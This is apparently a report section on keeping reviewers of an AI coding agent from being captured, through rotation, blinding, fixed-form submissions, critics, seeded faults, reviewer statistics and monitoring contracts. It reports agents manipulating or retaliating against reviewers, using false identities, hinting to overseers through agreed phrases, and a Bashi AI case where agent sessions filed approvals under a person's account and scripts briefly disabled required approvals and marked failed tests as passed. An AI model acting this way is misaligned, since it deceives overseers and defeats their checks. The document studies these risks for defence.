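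Two different models will probably fall in between, because they may have learned from similar text. If the correlation between their failures is 0.3, the argument would persuade both in 3.7 per cent of cases. The company can estimate the correlation by giving both models the same faulty changes and counting how often they miss the same ones. It can't work out the correlation just from knowing who developed the models.

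Rotating between models protects less than requiring two of them to agree. Suppose the company has four models and the agent finds an argument that always sways one of them but none of the others. If each change goes to one model at random, the argument works a quarter of the time. That is better than having the weak model review everything, but worse than using any of the other three. The company would choose rotation because it doesn't know which model is weak. If two different models had to approve each change, the argument alone would never get a change approved, because it would sway at most one of them.

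However, two reviewers block more good work than one. If each independently rejects 5 per cent of sound changes by mistake, together they block almost 10 per cent. The company could have one model review routine changes and two review changes to refunds or logins.

Rotation also creates a loophole if the agent can resubmit rejected work. If each attempt goes to a randomly chosen model, the agent has a 68 per cent chance of reaching the weak model within four attempts. The company can prevent this by sending a resubmitted change back to the model that rejected it and having an adjudicator settle disputes.

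### What the agent remembers

An agent keeps what it has learned about an overseer, whether from its team's records or from training on past approvals, after that overseer is replaced. If a company rotates five reviewers, the agent will eventually have met them all, and each one who returns will face an agent that has already learned how to persuade her. If the overseers are AI systems that rotate daily, this could happen within a week.

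*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes rotating both the agent and the AI systems that oversee it. A company could replace the agent's model version, retrain it on fresh data, or move it to different tasks. It could also rotate the overseers, partly so that they don't become good at spotting only the kinds of collusion they already know. The paper also recommends using models from different developers, citing a study by Keppo and colleagues in which such diversity reduced collusion among language-model agents. That result doesn't show that diversity makes an overseer harder to persuade.

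Idowu and colleagues did not test these proposals. They point out that a developer can alter a model slightly and release it under a new name, and that no accepted standard determines when it has become a different agent. This complicates penalties for AI agents, and it also affects rotation, because a company that replaces its agent with the next version may get the same habits back.

If the agent really does change, reviewers can no longer rely on its old track record and have to check its work closely until it builds a new one. Retraining may also remove useful lessons, such as how the company wants its code written, along with lessons about how to win over a particular reviewer.

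A simpler first step is to keep the company's coding rules in a document the agent can read and delete any notes it has made about individual reviewers. This won't remove what the agent has learned in training. To check for this, the company can send a random share of the agent's work to equally strict reviewers who have never reviewed it before. If the regular reviewers approve a larger share of the agent's faulty changes than the new reviewers do, either the agent has learned how to persuade the regular reviewers or they have grown used to it.

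## Limiting contact and blinding the review

A reviewer who has never met the agent still reads what it sends her. The company can control much of what she sees, including private messages, the agent's name and track record, its tone and its arguments, as well as what the agent learns about her decision. Some of what she would see helps her judge the work, so the company may do better to show it to her later than to withhold it.

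### Private channels

Lawyers call a private communication between one side and the person deciding the case an ex parte contact. Congress restricted such contacts in formal hearings before American federal agencies in 1976, as the ruling in FindLaw's *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* notes. The rule is section 557(d) of title 5 of the United States Code, which appears in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*. Its main parts are:

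- Outsiders with an interest in the case may not communicate privately about its merits with anyone involved in the decision, or knowingly get someone else to do so.
- The officials may not start such a conversation either.
- An official who takes part in one must put it on the public record, including a memo of anything the two sides said aloud.
- If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require it to show why it should not lose its case as a result.

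A related section bars the official who hears the evidence from consulting anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part (vLex, *5 U.S.C. § 554 Adjudications*).

The parties can still argue as much as they like, and Section 557 also entitles them to submit proposed findings with supporting reasons. The law requires only that they argue where the other side can see their arguments and answer them.

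The payments company could let the agent reach the engineer only through its review system, which would log every message. The rule would also have to cover the people who run the agent, since a manager who asks the engineer over lunch to hurry a change through is arguing the agent's case in private. It should cover anyone the agent recruits or invents to speak for it, as Mythos 5 did with its false identities. If the overseer is an AI system, the company can enforce the rule in software by giving the overseer only text from the logged channel. This restriction has to include the overseer's notes, because an agent that can write to them has a private channel.

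Penalties carry over less well, because an agent may not care whether it loses its case. The company can cancel the submission and have another reviewer start again. A bigger problem is that nobody may ever read the company's log, whereas a hearing usually has an opponent who reads the record and objects. Someone has to check a sample of the log, or the company has to supply an opponent.

The statute does not allow officials to withhold information from Congress. The company needs a similar exception, so that an agent or an engineer who notices a danger can report it to someone outside the review at any time.

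### Submissions in a fixed form

Keeping a copy of a persuasive message doesn't make it less persuasive. To weaken the message, the company could replace the agent's summary with a form with fields for what the change does, which tests cover it, its known weaknesses and how to undo it. The company's own software should fill in the test results, so that the agent can't report 400 passed tests without mentioning that none of them involves a refund.

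A separate AI system could restate any remaining free text as plain claims. Suppose the agent writes that its elegant fix is completely safe and that the support team desperately needs it today. The engineer would instead read that the agent claims the fix is safe but offers no evidence, and that the support team wants the change today.

There is some evidence that wording can mislead reviewers even when they don't know who wrote the text. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* examined research proposals that reviewers read without the applicants' names. It reported that the text features that predicted higher scores did not predict more innovative work afterwards.

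But a form can also leave out an explanation the engineer needs. Suppose the agent has left an odd one-second delay in the code because the bank's server drops requests that arrive too close together. If the form has no place to explain the delay, the engineer may have it removed, and refunds will start to fail. The restating system can do similar damage if it drops a "may" from one of the agent's claims. AI judges like those Chen and colleagues tested might not detect the change.

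The restating system should therefore cut praise and pressure but keep every factual claim and caveat. The company can test it by asking experts to compare a sample of originals with the restated versions. The engineer should be able to open the original once she has recorded a first judgement. If she often needs the original, the form is probably missing a question.

### Evidence first, context later

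Forensic scientists have developed a way to delay information without withholding it. DNA analysts often interpret samples that are damaged or contain DNA from several people, and they commonly know the suspect's profile while they do it. An analyst who expects a match may unintentionally see one in an ambiguous sample.

Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed to divide the work between two people. A case manager, who knows about the case, decides what to test. The analyst knows only what she needs and proceeds in a fixed order:

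1. She interprets the crime-scene sample alone. She writes down which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, whether some variants may be missing, and what would include or exclude a person.
2. She compares it with anyone whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim.
3. She calculates how common a matching profile would be in the population.
4. Only then does she see the suspect's profile.

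The analyst could still change her first interpretation as often as she liked, provided she documented each change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits the changes. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it.

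The laboratory could also have examiners record how confident they are at the start. An examiner who was unsure can easily justify changing her mind. If she was certain, a colleague might have to check the change blind, or the laboratory might forbid it. Dror and colleagues also suggest that when an examiner has many doubts about a sample, several examiners should assess it independently before anyone sees the suspect's sample.

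*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a later version that applies the idea to other kinds of expert evidence. Experts see only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

When Krane and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence that bias was a serious problem in DNA work. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, pointed out in a published commentary that nobody knew how often it happened, so they couldn't tell whether the remedy had worked. Krane and colleagues replied that the effect is so common in other fields that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts are immune. Brent Ostrum then read the studies they had cited. Several had tested only students, and a study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. Two small studies of fingerprint experts did find an effect, but context mostly moved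 the experts away from declaring a match.

Real cases also offer some support. Dror and colleagues mention an FBI study in which an examiner who wrongly declared a match had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the comparison print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its misidentification of a man named Mayfield.

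### One request, step by step

Suppose the payments agent changes what happens when the bank does not respond to a refund request. The review could go as follows:

1. The company's software acts as the case manager. It shows the engineer the code, the test results and the review policy, but not the agent's name or explanation.
2. She sees that the code now sends the request again after ten seconds, so the bank might pay a customer twice. She records a rejection with 80 per cent confidence, and notes that proof that the bank ignores repeated requests would change her mind.
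3. The software shows her the restated explanation. The agent claims that every repeat carries the same reference number and that the bank ignores duplicates.
4. She checks both claims. The code does reuse the number, but the bank promises to ignore duplicates for only 24 hours, and the code keeps trying for 48.
5. She changes her verdict to approval on condition that the repeats stop after 24 hours, and logs the reason. Her first judgement was confident, so a colleague who hasn't read the explanation checks what the bank's documentation says about duplicates.
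6. Finally, she sees the agent's verified track record on refund code and uses it to decide how much more testing the change needs.

She would have blocked a useful change if she had never seen the explanation, but if she had read it first, she might have accepted that the bank ignores duplicates and never looked for a time limit.

The track record comes last because it is easy to count twice. The standard way to combine a record with new evidence is

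odds of a fault after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose the engineer notices a warning sign that is five times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. If 8 per cent of an agent's changes are faulty, the odds of a fault are 8 to 92 before she sees the sign and 40 to 92 afterwards, or about a 30 per cent chance. If only 0.5 per cent of its changes are faulty, the chance after the sign is about 2.5 per cent. She should take the agent's record into account to this extent, and a company that hid it permanently would waste a lot of effort on good agents. But if a good record also leads her to dismiss the sign, she will put the chance at 0.5 per cent, a fifth of the correct figure. She avoids this by writing down how serious the sign is before she sees the record.

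Sequencing takes longer, and a reviewer who has already committed to a rejection may stand by it even after reading a sound explanation. The company could reserve the full procedure for changes to refunds and logins. Sequencing is easier to apply to AI overseers, because software can release the material in stages and store the first verdict where the overseer can't edit it.

### Hiding who did the work

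Scientific journals and conferences have tested what happens when reviewers don't know whose work they are judging. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at WSDM, a computer science conference. Four people reviewed each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and institutions.

Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top institutions. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for famous authors, 1.58 times for top universities and 2.10 times for top companies. Those odds would raise a paper's chance of a positive review from 50 per cent to 62 per cent if its author was famous, and to 68 per cent if it came from a top company. Papers with a female author seemed to do worse when reviewers saw the names, but the difference could have been due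 to chance.

However, reviewers had first bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who saw names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and preferred ones from top institutions, so the two groups may have reviewed papers for different reasons.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem. They used one finance paper by Vernon Smith, who had won a Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. A journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. Some received an invitation without an author's name, then a manuscript that showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. These reviewers wrote 313 reports.

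| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (little known) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Smith's name also improved the ratings for whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate, although every reviewer had the same data and figures. A reviewer might reasonably expect better work from a Nobel laureate, much as the engineer expects better work from an agent with a good record, but these reviewers seem to have let the name change how they read the evidence. Huber and colleagues doubt that favouritism explains this, since few of the reviewers are likely to have known Smith, and he would not have learned who praised him.

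The experiment used only one paper, and other studies have found smaller effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts attributed to different countries and universities, and found little sign that the attributions affected the ratings. A university's name on an abstract is a weaker cue than a Nobel laureate's name on a full paper, which may explain part of the difference.

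Blinding does little to reduce disagreement between reviewers. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) summarises a study in which each of 530 conference submissions received at least three reviews with author names visible and three with them hidden. The reviews agreed only moderately. Most of the papers that did best under one system were not among the best under the other, and neither system predicted well which papers would succeed. Differences between individual reviewers had the largest effect. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see the authors' names. Names may have given them a shared cue, in which case some of their agreement reflected the names rather than the papers.

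Blinding corrects one kind of bias in the company's reviews, but it won't make a poor reviewer accurate. The company can also use it to measure that bias. If the company hides the agent's name on a random fifth of the agent's changes and the engineer approves a noticeably smaller share of those than of the rest, the name is affecting her decisions.

### Recognising an agent by its style

Blinding only works if the reviewer can't guess who did the work. At a company with one agent, a reviewer who can tell that a machine wrote the work knows which agent it was. To prevent this, the company would have to mix work from several agents and from human programmers in one queue.

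Even then, style can reveal who the author is. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. An AI agent may produce that much text in a day. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2022) point out in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* that subtle signs of identity can appear throughout a piece of work, so removing a name may not be enough.

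Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, trained a simple classifier to guess which AI model had written each of 923 short summaries of the model's own methods. It was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for always guessing the most common model. When another AI system rewrote the summaries in a fixed form with four fields, the classifier's accuracy fell to 18 per cent. Removing only the formatting barely reduced its accuracy, so most of the clues were in the choice of words.

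Rewriting the summaries in a fixed form did not make it harder to tell what kind of method each one described, which suggests that a fixed form can hide much of the style and keep the main content. Some clues to which model wrote a summary remained, and they may lie in what the models did. An engineer who has read one agent's code for six months could also recognize its work better than a simple classifier can, because the code has a style too.

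Laurito and colleagues found that AI models prefer text written by AI systems, even when no author is named. Having the same system rewrite the explanations of both human programmers and agents may also help, because neither group then benefits from that preference.

### Hiding the reviewer

In two-way blinding, the reviewer does not know whose work she is judging, and the agent does not know who the reviewer is. The agent therefore can't look up her past decisions, choose the arguments that work best on her, do her a favour, or attack her in public, as the agent MJ Rathbun did to Scott Shambaugh.

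Suppose half of the company's reviewers approve 10 per cent of faulty changes when the explanation is technical and 2 per cent when it is plain, while the other half respond the opposite way. An agent that knows its reviewer can get 10 per cent of its faulty changes approved. If it has to guess, it will average 6 per cent. The agent can still learn what works on most people, so two-way blinding doesn't help against an argument that sways everyone.

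The reviewer's writing can reveal who she is, or at least what persuades her. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models recognised susceptible users from what they wrote. So the company would also need to restate her questions and comments, and avoid patterns such as always sending login changes to the same person. It should keep a private record of who reviewed what so it can still hold reviewers responsible.

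Nobody seems to have measured how much this protects reviewers of AI agents. The closest example is an experiment on debate between AI systems by Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). They recorded each judge's beliefs beforehand and did not share them with the debaters, but they had no comparison group in which the debaters knew those beliefs.

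### Reasons for a rejection

Huang and colleagues found that detailed feedback can help a reviewed agent learn what will pass review. The company could instead reject work without giving reasons, but honest mistakes would then go uncorrected, as with appeals.

American agencies don't have that choice in formal hearings. Section 557 requires every decision to include findings and reasons on all the material issues, according to the Office of the Federal Register text. People who lose a case need reasons in order to appeal, and an official who has to write reasons down can't decide without any. An AI agent may have no claim to an explanation, but a customer waiting for a refund or the employee who assigned the task may well have one.

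The engineer should therefore always write full reasons for the company's records, but how much the agent sees of them could depend on what it would have to do to satisfy them. If she writes that a customer can receive the same refund twice, the reason is fairly safe to share because the agent has to fix the software. But if she writes that the explanation was too vague to inspire confidence, the agent can satisfy her with a better explanation and leave the code alone, so sharing that reason would mostly teach the agent what persuades her.

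Even a reason of the first kind can reveal too much if it describes the exact test that caught the fault, since the agent might fix only the case in that test. The company could name the fault and keep the test private. It should also keep the source of an objection out of the feedback, because an agent or team that knows who objected can retaliate, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

The team that runs the agent may pass on to it whatever the team learns. If a person needs the full reasons in order to appeal, the company can provide them on condition that they don't go into the agent's instructions or training data. This condition would be hard to enforce if the person also uses the agent to write the appeal.

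### Hearing an opponent

The company could let someone argue against the agent instead of limiting what the agent can say. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human or a weaker AI judge. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The engineer is the judge in a consultancy when only the payments agent explains its change to her.

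*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up three earlier studies, including one by Khan and colleagues from 2024. When a consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with the consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites accuracy of up to 88 per cent for non-expert human judges on difficult reading tasks.

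In Khan and colleagues' experiments, though, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting the missing evidence. A code reviewer already has the code, so those results probably overstate how much debate would help her.

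Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence. In their five human experiments, 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three short turns each. The judges chose the correct claim 41 per cent of the time before the debate and 58 per cent afterwards. With a single consultant, their accuracy did not improve.

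However, 58 per cent is only slightly better than guessing between two claims. Debate mostly helped people who began with a wrong belief to correct it. That is still relevant to capture, because a captured engineer also begins with a wrong belief, though hers would rest on months of experience with the agent.

AI judges gained less. Without instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance. Adding judges didn't reliably make the AI systems more accurate, although a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they adopted them, even if they had been more confident than the rest. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. A company that uses copies of one model as overseers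 may therefore do better to have them vote separately than discuss the case.

Elasky and colleagues studied a setup closer to code review, in which one AI system solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic made the judge considerably more accurate. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

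In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge repeated the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The judge also checked solutions much less often once there was a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is plausible.

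Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A company that wants to limit contact can therefore have the agent submit its work, the critic respond once, and the overseer decide without hearing from the agent again.

An agent can still mislead a judge when it faces an opponent. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can steer a judge even with truthful evidence by framing it strategically. Truth has some advantage, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. But they sometimes produced higher-quality arguments for the side they did not believe, so the engineer can't assume that the better-argued case is true.

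To combine the two approaches, the software could show the engineer the agent's restated explanation and the critic's objections at the same time, after she has recorded her first judgement on the code. The critic should run on a different model from the agent, and its training should reward it for reporting faults that others can confirm, or it may learn to invent faults.

Before relying on a critic, the company can test it on past code changes whose faults are known. If the critic recognises faulty changes no better than the overseer does, it is unlikely to help. The company should also check whether the overseer still tests the code after the critic gives its opinion, because an overseer that simply agrees with the critic has only shifted its trust from the agent to the critic.

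## Checking the overseers' own decisions

A company that rotates its reviewers and limits their contact with the agent can still have a reviewer who has been captured. To find out, it has to examine each reviewer's decisions and know which ones the reviewer actually made. That is hard to tell when reviewers use AI agents themselves.

### Approvals under a person's name

Bashi AI, a London startup, makes software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for an outside audit of its controls and had to show how every change reached its product. Its rules required someone other than the author to approve each change, and an automated test to pass, before the change entered the main version of the software.

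*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the company's records. Manji, its technical lead, ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code through his own account on GitHub, the platform that holds the code. Excluding routine updates by a bot, 263 changes entered the main version between 3 and 16 October. All had a valid approval and a passing test, but for 71 of them (27 per cent), the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, yet GitHub showed one person approving another's work.

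The company had intended this. A session reviewed each change, confirmed that the tests had passed and filed the approval. Sometimes it relayed a decision Manji had made, and sometimes he left the decision to the session. He kept no record of which decisions were his, so nobody can now tell whether a person decided on most of the 71 changes or very few.

The same account could also switch off the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, let one change through and restored the setting ten seconds later. Two days later, another script recorded four changes as having passed their test, although three had failed and the fourth had no test result before it went in.

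The evidence comes from one startup with a team of three, and Manji was studying his own practice with help from Claude. No auditor has assessed the evidence yet. However, the counts come from GitHub's records and saved transcripts, and the problem could arise wherever agents work through people's accounts.

### What to record

A company can ask an employee to explain an old decision, but it can't ask an agent whose session has ended, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. The company therefore has to record the agent's reasons at the time of the decision. Few teams seem to do so. Only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did.

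For each decision, the payments company should be able to answer these questions later:

| Question | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Who decided? | The person or AI system that made the decision and, separately, the account that filed it |
| On what evidence? | The exact version of the change, the test results at that moment, and what the reviewer opened or ran |
| After what contact? | Every message from the agent or its team, with the time |
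| What was the decision? | The first judgement, the final verdict, the reasons and any conditions |

Approval records need a separate field for conditions. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two changes on the condition that the team fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

A record is weak evidence if the agent can write it. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and accepting approvals only from accounts that no agent can use. He also suggests occasionally asking reviewers what they read. One of his engineers said that review agents read the code and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer checked their findings before posting. That is a real check, but it may miss whatever the agents missed.

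Capture may take six months to develop, so the company also has to keep its records long enough to cover that period. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could not examine sessions from before mid-September. For an AI overseer, the company should save the full text the overseer read, its notes and the model version so that the case can be run again.

### Seeded cases

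Airport security has a similar problem, because only the screener knows whether she is studying the X-ray image or daydreaming. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration tests its screeners by superimposing images of bombs on their screens and trying to smuggle weapons past them. These are seeded cases, which are tests with a known right answer hidden among real work.

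A false image tests whether the screener notices a bomb on her screen, while a smuggled weapon tests the whole checkpoint, including how staff respond to the person carrying it. The payments company can run the first kind of test by removing the refund check from one of the agent's real changes and putting the altered change in the engineer's queue. For the second kind, it can occasionally stage a full rehearsal, in which the engineer also receives replies to her questions and an appeal if she rejects the change.

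To test reviewers with seeded changes, the company needs realistic faults, experts who agree on the right verdict, and software that stops a seeded change from going live if a reviewer approves it. It also needs some unusual but sound changes, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The test then measures the share of violations each reviewer missed and the share of sound changes she blocked.

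When a company tests an engineer's review by planting a fault in an agent's code change, it should leave the agent's explanation attached. If the engineer has come to trust the agent's summaries too much, a test with the code alone may not reveal that. The company can let the agent finish and describe a sound change, then plant the fault. The engineer will then read an explanation that the agent wrote sincerely and in its usual style, but that no longer matches the code.

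Seeded cases are useless if reviewers recognise them, as they might if every planted fault is a missing check. AI overseers may be especially good at recognising them, since some of the newer models in AISI's simulations often suspected they were being tested. Seeded cases also cover only the faults someone at the company has thought of.

### A blind second review

To find out how the engineer judges ordinary work, the company can have a second reviewer judge a random sample of the work she has reviewed, without knowing what she decided. The surprise re-checks of auditors' readings in Gujarat used the same idea. The sample should include work she rejected, or the second reviewer will know that she approved everything in it.

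The rate of disagreement means little on its own. Two careful reviewers who each make independent mistakes in 10 per cent of cases will disagree in 18 per cent of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The direction is more informative, because two equally strict reviewers should disagree about equally often each way. Suppose the second reviewer looks at 200 of the engineer's decisions on the agent's work and disagrees with 30. If the engineer had approved 16 of those 30 changes and rejected 14, there would be no cause for concern. If she had approved 25 and rejected 5, or the reverse, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 times.

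The overseer may be lenient with every agent, so the company should repeat the test with her decisions on other agents' work. An expert should also settle the cases where she and the second reviewer disagree, since the second reviewer may be wrong.

Random samples often miss rare violations. If the engineer approves three serious violations among 1,000 changes, a random fifth of the changes will contain 0.6 of them on average. The second reviewer may also believe the same explanation that misled the engineer. To test for this, the company can hide the explanation from the second reviewer in half of the sample and see whether the two disagree more often in that half.

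### Statistics by reviewer and by pair

Decision records also let the company compare approval rates and review times with little extra work. Having the highest approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has been captured, because honest decision-makers with different outlooks and experience can differ enormously. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another.

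It is therefore better to compare the engineer with herself. The invented figures below assume that software assigns changes to reviewers at random.

| Share of changes approved | This agent | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 94% | 80% |
| Her colleagues | 84% | 80% |

She is as strict as her colleagues with other agents. Her colleagues approve this agent's work four percentage points more often than other agents' work, which suggests that it is slightly better. She approves it 14 points more often, which leaves a ten-point gap specific to her and this agent. If she has reviewed 200 changes in each group, the gap is about three times its standard error and probably not due to chance. With 50 in each group, the gap would be one and a half times its standard error, and the company should wait for more data.

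The company should also follow each pair over time. If the ten-point gap was there in the first week, the engineer may just like this agent's coding style. If the agent has captured her, the gap should open as they work together and then persist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that become shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex.

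False alarms are the main difficulty. Fifty reviewers and ten agents make 500 pairs to watch, so a monthly test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them will produce five false alarms a month. The measures also lose their value once people try to score well on them. If the company rewards long reviews, reviewers can leave the page open without reading it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that this sort of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance.

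### What a flag means

Seeded cases produce false alarms too. Suppose the company gives each of 100 reviewers 20 seeded violations and flags anyone who misses at least five. If a reviewer misses each violation with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a flag is

P(5 or more misses) = sum over k from 5 to 20 of C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. An ordinary reviewer who misses 10 per cent of violations has about a 4 per cent chance of a flag. A captured reviewer who misses 30 per cent has about a 76 per cent chance.

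If five of the 100 reviewers are captured, about half of the people the test flags will be innocent. The company will flag about four of the five captured reviewers and about four of the other 95. The table shows how these results change if the company uses a different threshold or more cases.

| Seeded violations | Misses that trigger a flag | Ordinary reviewers flagged (of 95) | Captured reviewers flagged (of 5) | Innocent share of those flagged |
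|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 12.6 | 4.5 | 74% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4.1 | 3.8 | 52% |
| 20 | 6 or more | 1.1 | 2.9 | 27% |
| 40 | 9 or more | 1.5 | 4.4 | 25% |

A flag should therefore lead to an inquiry rather than a penalty. The inquiry could begin by testing the reviewer on another 20 seeded violations, a test that would flag about three-quarters of the captured reviewers again but only one in 23 of the ordinary ones. Even two flags would not prove capture, because a poorly trained reviewer may also miss 30 per cent of violations.

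The calculation also assumes that a captured reviewer is equally careless with every agent's work. If one agent has captured the engineer through its summaries and months of pleasant cooperation, she may still judge other agents' work as well as ever, because she has no such history with them. Suppose this agent produces a fifth of the cases she reviews, and four of the 20 seeded violations are in its changes. If she misses 30 per cent of its violations but 10 per cent of all others, the chance that she is flagged falls from 76 to 13 per cent. It returns to 76 per cent only if all 20 seeded violations are in this agent's changes.

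Testing every pair that thoroughly would take too many cases, since a reviewer who works with ten agents would need 200. The company could use approval statistics to find suspicious pairs and focus its seeded cases on them. It should also test some other pairs at random, in case an agent manipulates only susceptible people and only in its riskiest changes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that missed test cases should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. The pattern of misses can help the company choose. A reviewer who misses all kinds of faults late in the day probably needs a break. If she misses one kind of fault in everyone's work, training should help, and if she misses faults mainly in one agent's work, someone else should review that agent. None of these remedies does much harm to a reviewer who turns out to be innocent.

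### Paying a reviewer to look

The company could also give its reviewers a reason to look carefully. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012), the published version of the paper that describes the airport tests, proposes a contract for monitors whose work nobody else can see.

In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she offers a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Ann instead secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is until he counts.

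Rahman's formal model adds a worker. The principal usually tells the worker to do his job but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and pays the monitor for correctly reporting which of the two happened. Let q be the share of cases with a staged violation and c the cost to the monitor of checking a case. The principal pays c/q for reporting a staged violation and c/(1 − q) for passing a clean case. The monitor's average gain per case is then:

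- if he checks, q × c/q + (1 − q) × c/(1 − q) − c = c
- if he approves everything unseen, (1 − q) × c/(1 − q) = c
- if he rejects everything unseen, q × c/q = c

At the basic payments, the engineer earns the same on average whether she checks each change, flags every change or passes every change, so slightly higher payments make checking the best choice. Suppose a check takes effort worth £10 to her and the company stages a violation in 5 per cent of cases. The basic payments are then £200 for catching a violation and £10.53 for passing a clean change. If the company raises both by a tenth, she earns an average of £12 a case by checking, after subtracting the effort, and £11 by guessing.

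The payments grow as staged violations become rarer. At 1 per cent, the company would owe £1,000 for each catch. Rahman acknowledges that real payments have limits.

The contract also assumes that the worker follows his instructions. If he misbehaves on his own and the monitor reports it, the monitor earns nothing, because the principal had told the worker to behave. The monitor still has reason to report as long as the violation might be staged. But the engineer would be right to resent going unpaid when she finds a real fault, so the company should investigate her report and pay for real violations too.

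Staged violations, which are faults the company plants in the code, can work when heavier penalties do not. A reviewer who sincerely believes the agent makes no mistakes still has a reason to read the code, because she knows the company plants faults in it. Staged violations will not help if she sees a fault and accepts the agent's explanation for it.

If the company turns these payments into training scores for an AI overseer, it should score correct approvals as well as correct rejections, or the overseer will learn to reject too much.

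### Whether the agent could tip her off

Rahman concedes that his contract does not prevent collusion. The worker could tell the monitor what instruction he had received, and neither would then have to make any effort. Rahman gives an alternative set of payments under which the worker has no reason to tell the monitor the truth, but the monitor could still buy the information from him.

An AI agent could tip the engineer off with an agreed phrase in its summary. It could also do so unintentionally, by describing a change more cautiously when it knows the change is faulty. An overseer that runs on the same model might learn to recognise this difference in wording without any agreement. Telling an agent to misbehave is also risky, because the instruction could remain in its notes or the behaviour could become part of its training.

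Ann's method avoids these problems because she takes the money herself and no worker knows about it. The company can do the same by having its software plant the fault after the agent has submitted its work, so that the agent has nothing to reveal. The company still has to keep the list of seeded cases from the team that runs the agent.

Rahman also mentions that the secret instruction could be harmless, such as telling the worker to change the colour of his socks. Similarly, the company could hide a harmless mark in some changes and ask reviewers to report it. This would be easy and safe, but it would show only that the engineer had looked, not that she could recognise a dangerous change.

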